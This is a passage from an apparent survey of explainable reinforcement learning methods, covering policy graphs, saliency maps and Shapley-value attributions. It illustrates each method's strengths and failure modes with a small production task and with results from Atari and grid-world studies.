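Topin and Veloso tested APG Gen on randomly generated instances of PrereqWorld, 100 for each measurement. In the first test, with 15 items, they gave the algorithm only some of the non-terminal states and had it classify the features of a state as important or unimportant. It classified over 93% of the features correctly when given 10% of the states, and 98.7% when given 80%. They attribute the remaining errors to the order of the splits, since the algorithm always makes the highest-scoring split first and never revises it.

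They then used the graphs to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead. When a prerequisite sometimes survived by chance, accuracy declined steadily with the number of steps. They take this as support for assuming that the next abstract state depends only on the current one.

The predictions were consistently correct in tasks without chance, which is hard to reconcile with the four-item example. Groups like the one in that example may be rare in the larger tasks, where a run takes about 30 actions, or the program may have applied the threshold differently from the published algorithm. The paper's graph for an eight-item task without chance has a probability of 1 on every arrow.

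The graphs stayed small as the number of states rose from 32 to 2³⁰, with the number of abstract states growing more slowly than the number of items. Topin and Veloso conclude that the size of the graph depends more on how many actions the agent needs to finish than on how many states there are. However, they always supplied half as many transitions as there were non-terminal states, or about 268 million transitions in the largest task. Running time is proportional to the number of transitions, so it will also grow with the task if larger tasks need more transitions.

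These tests favour the method because the features were binary from the start, the policies were deterministic and the values were exact. Errors in a neural network's values could lead the algorithm to split groups that belong together or merge groups that don't. Topin and Veloso were still conducting a user study when they published. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that the evidence for the graphs' interpretability is computational and that only experiments with people can establish whether the graphs are interpretable.

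### Equal values, different behaviour

Even exact values can be a poor stand-in for behaviour. Suppose a robot can start in either of two rooms. In both it first moves forward, but it then turns left in one room and right in the other, and it reaches the exit after the same number of steps. The action and the value are the same in both starting states, so APG Gen groups them together however low the threshold is. The graph then shows a robot that turns left or right with equal probability. A person who relied on the graph would think the robot unpredictable, although the room it starts in determines which way it turns.

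The algorithm may also make the opposite error. If two states differ in value only because one comes with a larger reward at the end, it may separate them even though the agent takes the same actions from both.

Scoring one feature at a time can also miss features that matter only in combination. For example, suppose the value of the states in a group is −1 if two binary features agree and −3 if they differ, with all four combinations equally common. The average is −2 whichever value either feature takes, so both features score 0. The agent may still treat these states differently, although Topin and Veloso argue that it treats the states in a group the same if no feature has a high score. Splitting the group on either feature would reveal the importance of the other.

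Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, raise a different objection to any method that starts by sorting states by action. For example, in a grid of four connected rooms, the squares where the agent moves up are scattered across the whole map. Such groups are precise, but a policy described as moves between them is hard to understand.

Their method groups states that the policy is likely to connect. It gives each transition a length equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, so the shortest path between two states is also the most likely one. States linked by likely paths tend to fall into the same group, and a state that lies on many paths out of a group tends to join that group. In the four-room grid, the groups match the rooms, and the method picks the doorways as intermediate goals. In larger tasks, it considers only states within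 a fixed number of moves of the current one, so it no longer maps the whole policy. Luss and colleagues report that this grouping improved people's understanding in a user study that tested how well they could predict the policy's behaviour.

Doorways show a person where the agent is heading, but the agent may take several different actions within one of Luss and colleagues' rooms. An abstract state in an APG gives the exact next action.

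### CAPS and the value of labels

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) builds policy graphs meant to be readable by people who know nothing about reinforcement learning. It needs at most 500 recorded steps. It scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded states and trains a decision tree to tell real points from artificial ones, so the tree's leaves mark out regions where real states are dense. Each region becomes an abstract state. The tree's data also include each state's action and value, because states that look similar may differ in either. Cutting the tree higher up gives a smaller, coarser graph.

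To choose the height, CAPS adds the error in the group values, the average unpredictability of the action within a group, and a penalty for each additional group. As printed, the formula for the value error compares a group's average value with the average value of the groups that follow it, but omits the reward received in between. In the four-item task, the exact chain therefore has an average error of ¾, while the three-group graph, which can't predict what follows item 4, has an error of ⅓. The action within each group is fully predictable in both graphs, and the size penalty favours the smaller one, so the formula would select the worse graph. With the reward included, the exact chain has an error of 0 and the three-group graph still has ⅓, so the choice would depend on how heavily size is penalised.

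Unlike APGs, CAPS describes each group in words. The user supplies simple statements about the task, such as "moving left slowly", with a test for each. CAPS adds a statement to a group's label if it is true of a large enough share of the group's states. An earlier method by Hayes and Shah accepted only statements that were true of every state in a group, so one exception could leave the group without any label. The labels don't affect how CAPS groups states. CAPS also marks critical groups in its graph, using Huang and colleagues' entropy measure.

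McCalmon and colleagues applied CAPS, APGs and Zahavy and colleagues' method to neural-network agents in five standard tasks, and measured how often each graph gave the action the agent took. CAPS did about as well as the other two methods or better, except in a grid world where the policy was so regular that an APG could practically memorise it.

The user study used Mountain Car, in which a car at the bottom of a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right and has to build momentum by rolling back and forth. Workers recruited online saw a frame from the game and one of the graphs, and had to say which abstract state the frame belonged to. They then learned the correct answer and had to predict the agent's next action.

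| Graph shown | Correct state | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | – |
| APG | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but those figures cover only the 20 responses in which people spent longest on each graph. Over all responses, the figures are 70% and 16%, still a large difference.

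The cause is less clear. The other two graphs had no descriptions in words, and a person who sees an unlabelled node has little chance of matching it to a picture of a car on a slope. The study therefore gives good evidence that people need labels, but it can't show that CAPS also forms better groups. Testing that would require putting the same kind of labels on an APG. Without a graph, people were right only 3% of the time, although guessing at random among the car's three possible actions would be right about a third of the time. Presumably they expected the car to accelerate towards the goal. A graph is most useful when, as here, the agent's behaviour goes against what people expect.

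In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) extended CAPS to answer "why not?" questions. They change the agent's action in critical states and measure how long it then takes to reach the goal and how often it fails. Users can then see how a different action would have changed the outcome, which an ordinary policy graph leaves out because it shows only the agent's own choices. In their second user study, at least 68.2% of participants became more confident that they understood the agent after asking three such questions, though their understanding may not have improved.

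### Graphs built from observation alone

APG Gen and CAPS both use the agent's value function. An outside auditor may only be able to watch what the agent does, without access to its value function or network. Several methods need only this kind of access because people choose the groups. Saulières counts five methods that turn a policy into a graph of abstract states. Three of them, all more recent than APGs, use yes-or-no descriptions fixed in advance.

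Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, start from such descriptions and group all states that match on every description into one node. They count how often the agent takes each action in a node and where it ends up, and use these frequencies as probabilities. The method doesn't use values, so it avoids the errors that equal values can cause.

However, the choice of descriptions is now critical. In the production task, "holds item 3" and "holds item 4" together give the exact four-state chain. "Holds item 4" alone gives only two nodes. In one of them, the agent makes item 3 in half the states and item 1 in the other half, so an observer could easily conclude that it chooses at random.

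Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also want to explain what an agent is trying to achieve, since people usually explain behaviour by its purpose. The user proposes a goal the agent might have, such as delivering a soup in a cooking game, and the method uses the graph to calculate how strongly the agent's behaviour in each state points towards that goal. The user sets a threshold above which the goal counts as an intention. The user can then learn from the graph what the agent is doing now, how it will pursue the goal, and how a particular action helps or hinders it.

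The threshold controls a trade-off between how much of the behaviour the graph can explain and how reliable the explanations are. If the agent rarely seems to intend anything, the user can propose other goals or redraw the groups. The researchers note that people risk deceiving themselves when they attribute intentions to an opaque system, and offer numerical measures of reliability as a check. These measures can only test goals that a person has already proposed.

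## Heat maps of what the agent responds to

The quality of a policy graph depends on the features that define its groups. An agent that plays a video game from the screen receives thousands of pixels, and no single pixel means much to a person. A saliency map needs no human-made features. It scores each part of the image by how much that part affects the network's output and shows the scores as a heat map over the image. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) used saliency maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* partly because hand-made features are impractical for agents that learn from pixels. They also wanted an explanation that comes from the original network and that people can read without understanding t-SNE clusters.

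### Gradients and blurred patches

The simplest saliency map uses derivatives. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, describe it for action values. Close to a given state s₀, a linear function approximates the network:

Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀.

Each entry of w is the rate at which the action value changes as the corresponding pixel gets brighter. The pixels with the largest entries, ignoring sign, need the smallest change to shift the action value by a given amount.

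Gradient maps are cheap to compute but often hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues' explanation is that the gradient points towards whatever tiny change would most increase the output, and this change may not look like anything that can happen in the game. They therefore choose the change themselves and blur one small patch at a time. For a frame I and a pixel (i, j), the altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

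where A is a blurred copy of the frame, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades out around it. A grey square would add an edge and a colour that were not there before. A blur mostly makes it less certain where an object is.

The agents in this study have one network that outputs both a policy and an estimate of the state value, so each patch gets two scores:

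S_π(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

S_V(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here π_u is the list of numbers, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. The first score measures the effect on the policy and the second the effect on the value estimate.

In Pong, the agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But while the agent was preparing the shot, the map showed it responding strongly to its own paddle and hardly at all to the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because this opponent is predictable. The map alone can't establish this, because the method blurs only the current frame, and the network's memory of earlier frames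 may already contain the ball's course.

The maps also helped the researchers find faults. Some partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents responded to the corridors they had cleared but not to the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost earned zero, the same as an uneventful step.

In their best-known test, the researchers trained networks to copy a strong agent and added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. These pixels encoded the strong agent's most likely action for some networks and were random for the control networks. After 3 million frames of training, every network scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games. With the maps, 58% of 31 students picked the control agent as having the more robust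 strategy, up from 35% without them.

Greydanus and colleagues show this difference in pictures but do not measure it. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that this is the only case in which they verify their maps, and that they had inserted the answer themselves. A single shortcut in a fixed corner of the screen is also about the easiest thing to find with such a map.

### Objects and chosen actions

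Iyer and colleagues found pixel maps too vague to show which objects matter. Their program finds objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them, paints over one object at a time in the background colour, and computes

w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a),

where sₒ is the state without the object. A positive score means that the object raises the value of the chosen action, as a pellet might, and a negative score means that it lowers it. The cost grows only with the number of objects. Someone has to supply the stored pictures, however, so this method gives up part of the advantage of working on raw pixels. The maps did not make people significantly better at predicting Ms. Pac-Man's next move.

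In state 0011 of the production task, the agent makes item 1, with an action value of 0. Without item 3, the state is 0001, where trying to make item 1 has a value of −3, so item 3 scores 3. Without item 4, the state is 0010 and the value is −2, so item 4 scores 2. Item 3 scores higher because it takes longer to replace, although the agent needs both items equally to make item 1.

An object can thus score highly because it improves the whole situation, even if it does not affect which action is best. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish traps two black pieces with a bishop move. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so the earlier methods mark it as important. Greydanus and colleagues' method also marks one black pawn, because removing it makes a different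 bishop move more attractive and so changes the policy's output.

Their own method, SARFA, has one term for each problem. The first term, specificity, converts the action values into shares that add up to 1 and measures how much the share of the chosen action â falls when the feature is removed:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If every action value drops by the same amount, as it roughly does without the queen, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0. The second term, relevance, compares the shares of the other actions among themselves before and after the change. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they differ. SARFA then combines the terms with a harmonic mean, which is low if either term is low:

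K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

SARFA gives items 3 and 4 the same score, about 0.51, for making item 1 in state 0011, because the score doesn't depend on how long each item takes to replace. In state 0111, removing item 2 raises the share of "make item 1" from 0.48 to 0.57, because making item 2 would now be a serious mistake. This makes both Δp and S negative, although the paper defines scores as lying between 0 and 1.

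To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues asked three strong chess players to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores matched the players' choices better than the two earlier methods or either of its terms alone. This shows that the maps agree with human reasoning about the position, but Stockfish may arrive at the same move in another way.

### Two items that matter only together

Suppose that one unit in a network for the production task computes

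relu(x₃ + x₄ − 1),

where x₃ and x₄ are the digits for items 3 and 4, and relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The unit outputs 1 if the agent holds both items and 0 otherwise. It could be the unit that tells the rest of the network to make item 1.

In state 0000, the sum inside the brackets is −1. A small change to either digit leaves it negative, so the gradient is zero for both items. Changing either digit to 1 raises the sum only to 0, so the output is still 0. Gradient and perturbation methods therefore both assign the two items zero importance for this unit, even though the unit depends only on them.

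In 0011 both methods give each item a score of 1. These scores add up to 2, but the output is only 1, so the scores can't be shares of the output. In 0001, adding item 3 changes the output and removing item 4 does not, so only item 3 seems to matter. These results are correct about single changes, and they mislead only if a reader takes "no effect from this change" to mean "the unit does not use this feature".

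Redundant features cause the opposite difficulty. If a unit responds whenever the agent holds at least one of the two items, removing either one has no effect in 0011, because the other remains. This can happen in real agents. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a Pong agent that reached the maximum score while using the opponent's vertical position as an estimate of the ball's. A network that can get the same information from two sources may hardly react when a blur hides one of them.

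The remedy is to change several features together, but n features have 2ⁿ combinations. Shapley values average over these combinations. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) studies policies that control robots from images and instructions, using an attribution method that accounts for interactions between features. It ranks blocks of the input, then reruns the whole task either without the top-ranked blocks (deletion) or with only those blocks (insertion). Higher scores are better in both tests.

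| Ranking method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| *IMPACT-VLA* | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Remove one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Measure the immediate change in action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Removing one block at a time did about as well as the new method in the deletion test and much worse in the insertion test. This may be because some tasks need two pieces of information, as the unit above suggests. Deleting either piece makes such a task fail, but keeping only one is not enough to succeed, so a ranking that misses combinations does worse in the insertion test. Even the best insertion score is low. The third row is a reason for caution about ordinary heat maps, which also measure the immediate change in output, because whatever changes the next action most does not always decide whether the robot succeeds.

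### Claims that nobody tested

By 2019, researchers regularly used saliency maps to support claims about what an agent had learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

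Atrey and colleagues suggest stating in each claim which object is salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. One can then change the game and see whether the pattern holds. They prefer changing the game to altering the picture, because blurring a patch or removing an object can produce an image that the game would never generate, and the network's response to it may mean little. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters set the position of every object, and trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They tested three claims with gradient, perturbation and object maps.

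The first hypothesis was that the Breakout agent aims at tunnels through the wall, based on the tunnel's high saliency on the map. If so, the tunnel should stay salient when the whole wall moves sideways. But its saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

The second concerned the score display in Amidar, which was often as salient as the player's figure. The agent may have been using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The agent's reward changed in every case, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the display stayed close to normal. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency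 ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was significant.

The third was that enemies become more salient as they approach. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance and its saliency were weakly correlated, positively for some enemies and negatively for others. When the researchers moved the enemies, distance had almost no effect on saliency for any of the five.

The researchers conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring and should not serve as explanations by themselves. The experiments support this, but they are stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. The Breakout network may respond to tunnels in some parts of the wall but not others, in which case the map is accurate and "it aims at tunnels" is too general. The researchers also measured how the saliency changed in Breakout, not where the agent sent the ball. In Amidar, the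 map correctly showed that the agent depends on the score, since tampering with the score did harm, but the map's brightness did not show how much harm each kind of tampering would do.

### Using maps to check a learned reward

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) apply saliency maps to learned reward functions and use them as Atrey and colleagues recommend, to suggest hypotheses that they then test. For many real tasks nobody can write down a reward function, so a network has to learn one from people, and it may learn the wrong thing. Michaud and colleagues argue that a goal is often simpler than the means of reaching it, so a reward function may be easier to inspect than a policy. They trained their networks on the true rewards of simple environments so that they had a known answer to compare with.

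In one of these, an agent moves through a grid to a goal block and earns a reward of 1 when it covers the block. The block is in one of two corners, chosen at random. The reward network receives an image from before each step and one from after it. It needs the first image to calculate the reward correctly, because the agent hides the goal block in the second. The gradient map showed that the network responded almost entirely to the second image.

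The researchers guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the step and 1 if not. They tested this with images made by hand. With no goal block, the network gave a reward close to 1. With two blocks, one of them covered by the agent, it gave about 0 when the correct reward was 1. With many blocks, its output was strongly negative.

They also applied Greydanus and colleagues' blur to reward networks for Atari games. In Breakout, the network responded mostly to the ball. In Seaquest, the network responded mostly to the score display, because that display changes in the same frame as the reward. Breakout's display changes one frame after the reward. Removing the display left the Breakout network's output unchanged but made the Seaquest network's output much noisier.

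However, this noise did less damage than one might expect. The table gives the true reward earned by agents in Seaquest.

| Seaquest | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| With score display | 1,746 | 712 |
| Without score display | 934 | 540 |

Agents trained on the learned reward earned 41% as much as those trained on the true reward with the display, and 58% as much without it. The grid world gave a similar result. With goal blocks in both corners, the network's rewards were wrong everywhere, but reaching a goal still earned slightly more than anything else. Agents trained on these rewards did almost as well as those trained on the true reward.

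Michaud and colleagues conclude more generally that saliency methods count every change in output, even though many changes to a reward function, such as doubling all rewards, do not affect the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the numbers only slightly and still alter the policy completely.

### Comparing the maps with one another

Maps used to suggest hypotheses should at least depend on what the network has learned. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested five methods for this in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, using agents that play four Atari games and 1,000 states from each game.

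Their first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, recomputing the map each time. A map that hardly changes can't be showing what the network learned. Most of the methods passed. The maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when the output layer became random, even though this layer affects the decision most directly. Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the formula, which adds up changes over all actions. When they measured only the change for the chosen action, the map depended far more on the learned weights. This supports Puri and colleagues' criticism without relying on human judgement.

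The second test starts from an image with every pixel hidden and uncovers the pixels in order of their scores. If the map is right, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. The researchers measured the action value and the advantage, which is the action value minus the state value. They hid the pixels with black in one version of the test and with random colours in another. These are the results for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher numbers are better within each column.

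| Map | Action value, black | Action value, random | Advantage, black | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square over each patch | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE (many random masks) | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

No method did well in every test. When the test hid pixels with black, covering patches with black squares was best at finding what affects the action value, and SARFA was best for the advantage. When the test used random colours instead, both did worse than a random map in this game. After the researchers changed how SARFA altered the image, it did well with random colours but no better than chance with black. A heat map of this kind therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one way of altering the image, and the user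 has to decide which way is meaningful.

The difference between the columns for action value and advantage is not a fault of the maps. The game's score display, for example, indicates how well the agent is doing but need not affect its next move. All the other methods regularly highlighted it, while none of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at did. (Their appendix prints K as the divergence itself instead of 1/(1 + D), which would reward the features that SARFA is supposed to exclude. If their program did the same, they tested a different measure.)

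*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers in this field now commonly evaluate explanations by removing or restoring the features marked as important. This test can rule out bad heat maps but may not single out one good map. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares three gradient-based methods on neural networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the input that the gradient method ranked highest changed the network's decision in about half of all steps, and this share, averaged over the networks, differed by no more than 0.02 between the three methods. However, the methods highlighted different kinds of input, so each would have given a person a different explanation.

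### After the Atari pictures

Most of the early findings came from a researcher looking at a few frames from one trained agent. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) instead measure how saliency changes throughout training. They add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to an object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average the total over a fixed set of images. Because the images stay the same, a change in the average has to come from the network's weights and not from the object's size or sharp edges. People have to label the objects, so this method also relies on human-made categories.

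Beylier and colleagues compare agents trained with four different algorithms on four Atari games, agents trained with different rewards in Pong, and a simulated human body that receives both vision and information about its own posture. They then look for matching differences in behaviour, for instance by changing the colour of the bricks in Breakout, and repeat the main analyses with other saliency methods. They report that the algorithms lead to different patterns of reliance, that some agents depend too heavily on a redundant sense, and that measurable differences in behaviour accompany these patterns. This answers much of Atrey and colleagues' complaint about untested explanations. Beylier and colleagues accept, however, that no correct map exists for such agents to compare theirs with.

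*A Differentiable Atari VCS* takes up this last problem by using the game console as a test case. The console's workings are fully known, and gradient methods can run on its differentiable version, so researchers can check an explanation against the real mechanism. A method that fails this test would be hard to trust on a neural network, but even one that passes might fail there, because nobody designed the network's workings and it may spread a single feature over many units.

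Saliency is also used in training. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the gradient of the action value for each image, masks all but the highest-ranked pixels, and uses the result to teach the network which regions to represent. If a feature has a zero gradient because it matters only in combination with another, as in state 0000, the mask may hide it from the network that is supposed to learn about it.

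## Sharing a decision among features with Shapley values

One unit in the production task depends only on items 3 and 4, but in state 0000, changing one item at a time makes both look irrelevant to it. Shapley values avoid this problem by considering every combination of features. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in game theory in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

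*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two together do. If the parties join a coalition one at a time in random order, the second to join always creates the majority. Each party is equally likely to be second, so all three have the same voting power, with a Shapley value of 1/3 each.

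To explain a policy, one puts features in the place of parties. Let g(C) be some output of the agent, such as the probability of an action, when only the features in the set C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in g when i is revealed, taken over all orders in which the features can be revealed:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ g(C ∪ {i}) − g(C) ].

The sum runs over all sets C that do not contain i, and n is the number of features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in C come before i.

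### Four rules for sharing credit

There is usually no correct answer to check such scores against, so Shapley's approach is to agree beforehand on the rules that a fair division must follow. There are four of these rules, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.
- Symmetry: two features get the same score if revealing either one always has the same effect, whatever else is known.
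- Nullity: a feature gets 0 if revealing it never changes the output.
- Linearity: if an output is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Shapley proved that only one division satisfies all four. Nullity does not follow from the other three, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Dividing the total equally among all features satisfies the other three but gives credit to features that do nothing.

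Gradients and single changes break the efficiency rule, because their scores can add up to more than the output.

### One state, two sets of scores

Suppose the agent holds each of items 2, 3 and 4 with probability one half, independently of the others. Hiding an item then means averaging over whether the agent holds it.

In state 0011 the state value is 0, and the average over all eight non-terminal states is −1.5, so the features share a difference of 1.5. State values in this task follow V = −3 + 2x₃ + x₄, where x₃ and x₄ are the digits for items 3 and 4. Learning that the agent holds item 3 therefore always raises the average by 1, and learning that it holds item 4 always raises it by 0.5, so these are the two items' Shapley values. Item 2 gets 0.

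The scores are different for the probability that the agent makes item 1, which it does only if it holds both items 3 and 4. With nothing known, this probability is 1/4. It rises to 1/2 when the agent is known to hold one of the two items, and to 1 when it is known to hold both. Item 3 adds 1/4 if it is revealed before item 4 and 1/2 if it is revealed after, so its average is 3/8, and item 4 gets the same.

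In state 0000 the agent never makes item 1. Learning that either item is missing lowers the probability of making item 1 from 1/4 to 0, and learning about the other then changes nothing. Each item's Shapley value is the average of −1/4 and 0, or −1/8. In this state, Shapley values show a dependence that changing one feature at a time does not.

In state 0000, the agent makes item 4. The Shapley values for the probability of that action are 1/2 for item 4 and 0 for item 3. For the state value, they are −1 for item 3 and −0.5 for item 4. The absence of item 3 is therefore the main reason for the low state value, but it contributes nothing to the choice of action.

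### Hiding a feature that another one reveals

When features are correlated, there are two common ways to hide one, and they can give very different scores. The marginal method keeps the known features as they are and fills in the hidden ones from other, randomly chosen states. The conditional method averages only over states that match the known features. For the probability of action a in state s, the two are

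marginal: g(C) = E[ π(s_C, S_rest, a) ]

conditional: g(C) = E[ π(S, a) | S_C = s_C ],

where π(s, a) is the probability of action a in state s, s_C stands for the known feature values, S for a randomly chosen state and S_rest for its values of the hidden features.

Suppose the agent only encounters the states 0000, 0001, 0110 and 0111, all equally often, so that it holds item 2 exactly when it holds item 3. For the state value in 0111, the marginal method again gives 1 to item 3, 0.5 to item 4 and 0 to item 2. With the conditional method, learning about either item 2 or item 3 also reveals the other, so whichever of the two comes first in an ordering gets the credit. Items 2, 3 and 4 therefore each get 0.5, although item 2 has no effect on the value.

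The marginal method uses the values of states such as 0011, which this agent never encounters. This is not a problem if the values come from a complete table. But a neural network that wasn't trained on such states may output almost anything for them, and the scores will include these arbitrary outputs. In other tasks the mixed state may even be impossible, such as a Minesweeper board with numbers that no arrangement of mines could produce.

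Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional method for this reason. They also prove that, of all policies that see only the known features, the conditional average comes closest to the original policy in mean squared error. They respond to the complaint that the method gives credit to unused features by arguing that a neural network usually makes some use of every feature, so a guarantee of zero for unused ones matters little. This does not fully answer the complaint, because even if a network used item 2 only slightly, half of item 3's credit would still go to item 2.

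Their own example of a self-driving car has the same difficulty. The car follows the direction on road signs and ignores the distance. The sign at the first junction points right and gives 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. The distance alone reveals the direction in these two states, so the conditional method gives each feature 0.25 for the right turn. If we assume instead that the car would choose at random without seeing the direction, the direction gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0.

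Both divisions satisfy all four axioms. The axioms determine how to share a given total, but someone still has to decide what the agent would do without a feature. The conditional scores suit an observer who wants to know which features help predict the action, but they can mislead an engineer who wants to know which features the car uses.

### Why explaining a value does not explain performance

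Earlier researchers applied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, to agents' policies and value functions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argue that scores for a value function do not show which features the agent needs to do well. The value function predicts the return, or total future reward, of an agent that sees every feature. If we hide a feature from the prediction, the agent still sees it and behaves as before.

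They illustrate this with a small grid in which the agent's best move is always north. The value is 8 in the two squares of the bottom row and 9 in the two above them, so the average is 8.5. In a bottom square, the row number gets a score of −0.5 for the value. But the row number contributes nothing to the agent's performance, because the agent would still go north and earn 8 without knowing its row.

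In noughts and crosses the error is the opposite. When the agent and its opponent both play perfectly, they always draw, so the value is 0 in every position and every square gets a score of 0. But if the opponent has two marks in a line, the agent will lose unless it sees them and blocks the third square.

Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), measures performance by letting the agent act with some features hidden. Whenever the agent is in the state being explained, it picks its action with the conditional probabilities given above. In all other states it follows its usual policy. The output g(C) is this agent's expected return. The 2025 paper computes separate Shapley values for this quantity and two others. The three are behaviour (the probability of an action), outcome (the return the agent gets when it acts on partial information) and prediction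 (an estimate of the fully informed agent's return).

In state 0011, an agent that knows none of the features makes item 1 with probability 1/4. Otherwise it tries to make an item it already has, wastes a step and chooses again, so its expected return is −3. If it knows that it has one of the two necessary items, the probability is 1/2 and the expected return is −1. If it knows that it has both, the return is 0. Knowing about an item therefore adds 2 to the expected return if that item is revealed first and 1 if it is revealed second, so each item's outcome score is the average, 1.5.

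| Quantity explained in state 0011 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: the state value | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Behaviour: the probability of making item 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Outcome: the return with partial information | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Only the prediction scores rank item 3 above item 4. In state 0000, the scores can even differ in sign. The absence of item 4 lowers the predicted return by 0.5, but knowing about that absence raises the agent's actual return by 1, because the agent then makes item 4 at once.

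### What the scores revealed in small games

In a second grid, knowing a feature can lower the agent's expected return. The best move is east in one bottom square and north everywhere else the agent goes. In the other bottom square, the expected return is 6.83 if the agent knows neither coordinate, 7 if it knows only its column, and 6.5 if it knows only its row. Knowing only the row misleads the agent because it suggests that the agent may be in the square where east is best. The column therefore gets an outcome score of about 0.33 and the row about −0.17. When Beechey and colleagues hid features in every state, not just one, and averaged the results over the states the agent visits, the column scored 1.43 and the row 0.64.

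In a third grid, looking at behaviour scores alone would be misleading. In one state, the column contributed more than the row to the probability of the best action, but the two contributed equally to the return because knowing the column also made the worst action more likely.

The 2025 paper finds a similar contrast in a tiny version of Mastermind, where the agent must guess a code of two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is right. This clue gets a high positive score for the agent's next guess and for its outcome, because it narrows the possible codes. Its prediction score is strongly negative, because one correct letter leaves two possible codes (AB and BA), while no correct letters would have left only BB.

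In a game with two dice, however, prediction scores match the agent's choices. The agent can re-roll either die and gets a reward if the game ends with a total of at least 10. In every state, a die has a negative score if and only if the best policy re-rolls it. With a 3 and a 6, for example, the 3 scores −0.22 and the 6 scores 0.23, and the best policy re-rolls only the 3.

Minesweeper is a harder test, with 16 squares, two mines and about 175,000 states. In two successive positions, the same square had by far the highest outcome score. The agent opened it in the first position, and its number was the only one that settled where the second mine was. The mined squares had negative outcome scores in the second position. The researchers guessed that knowing a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it, and the behaviour scores for opening each square supported the guess.

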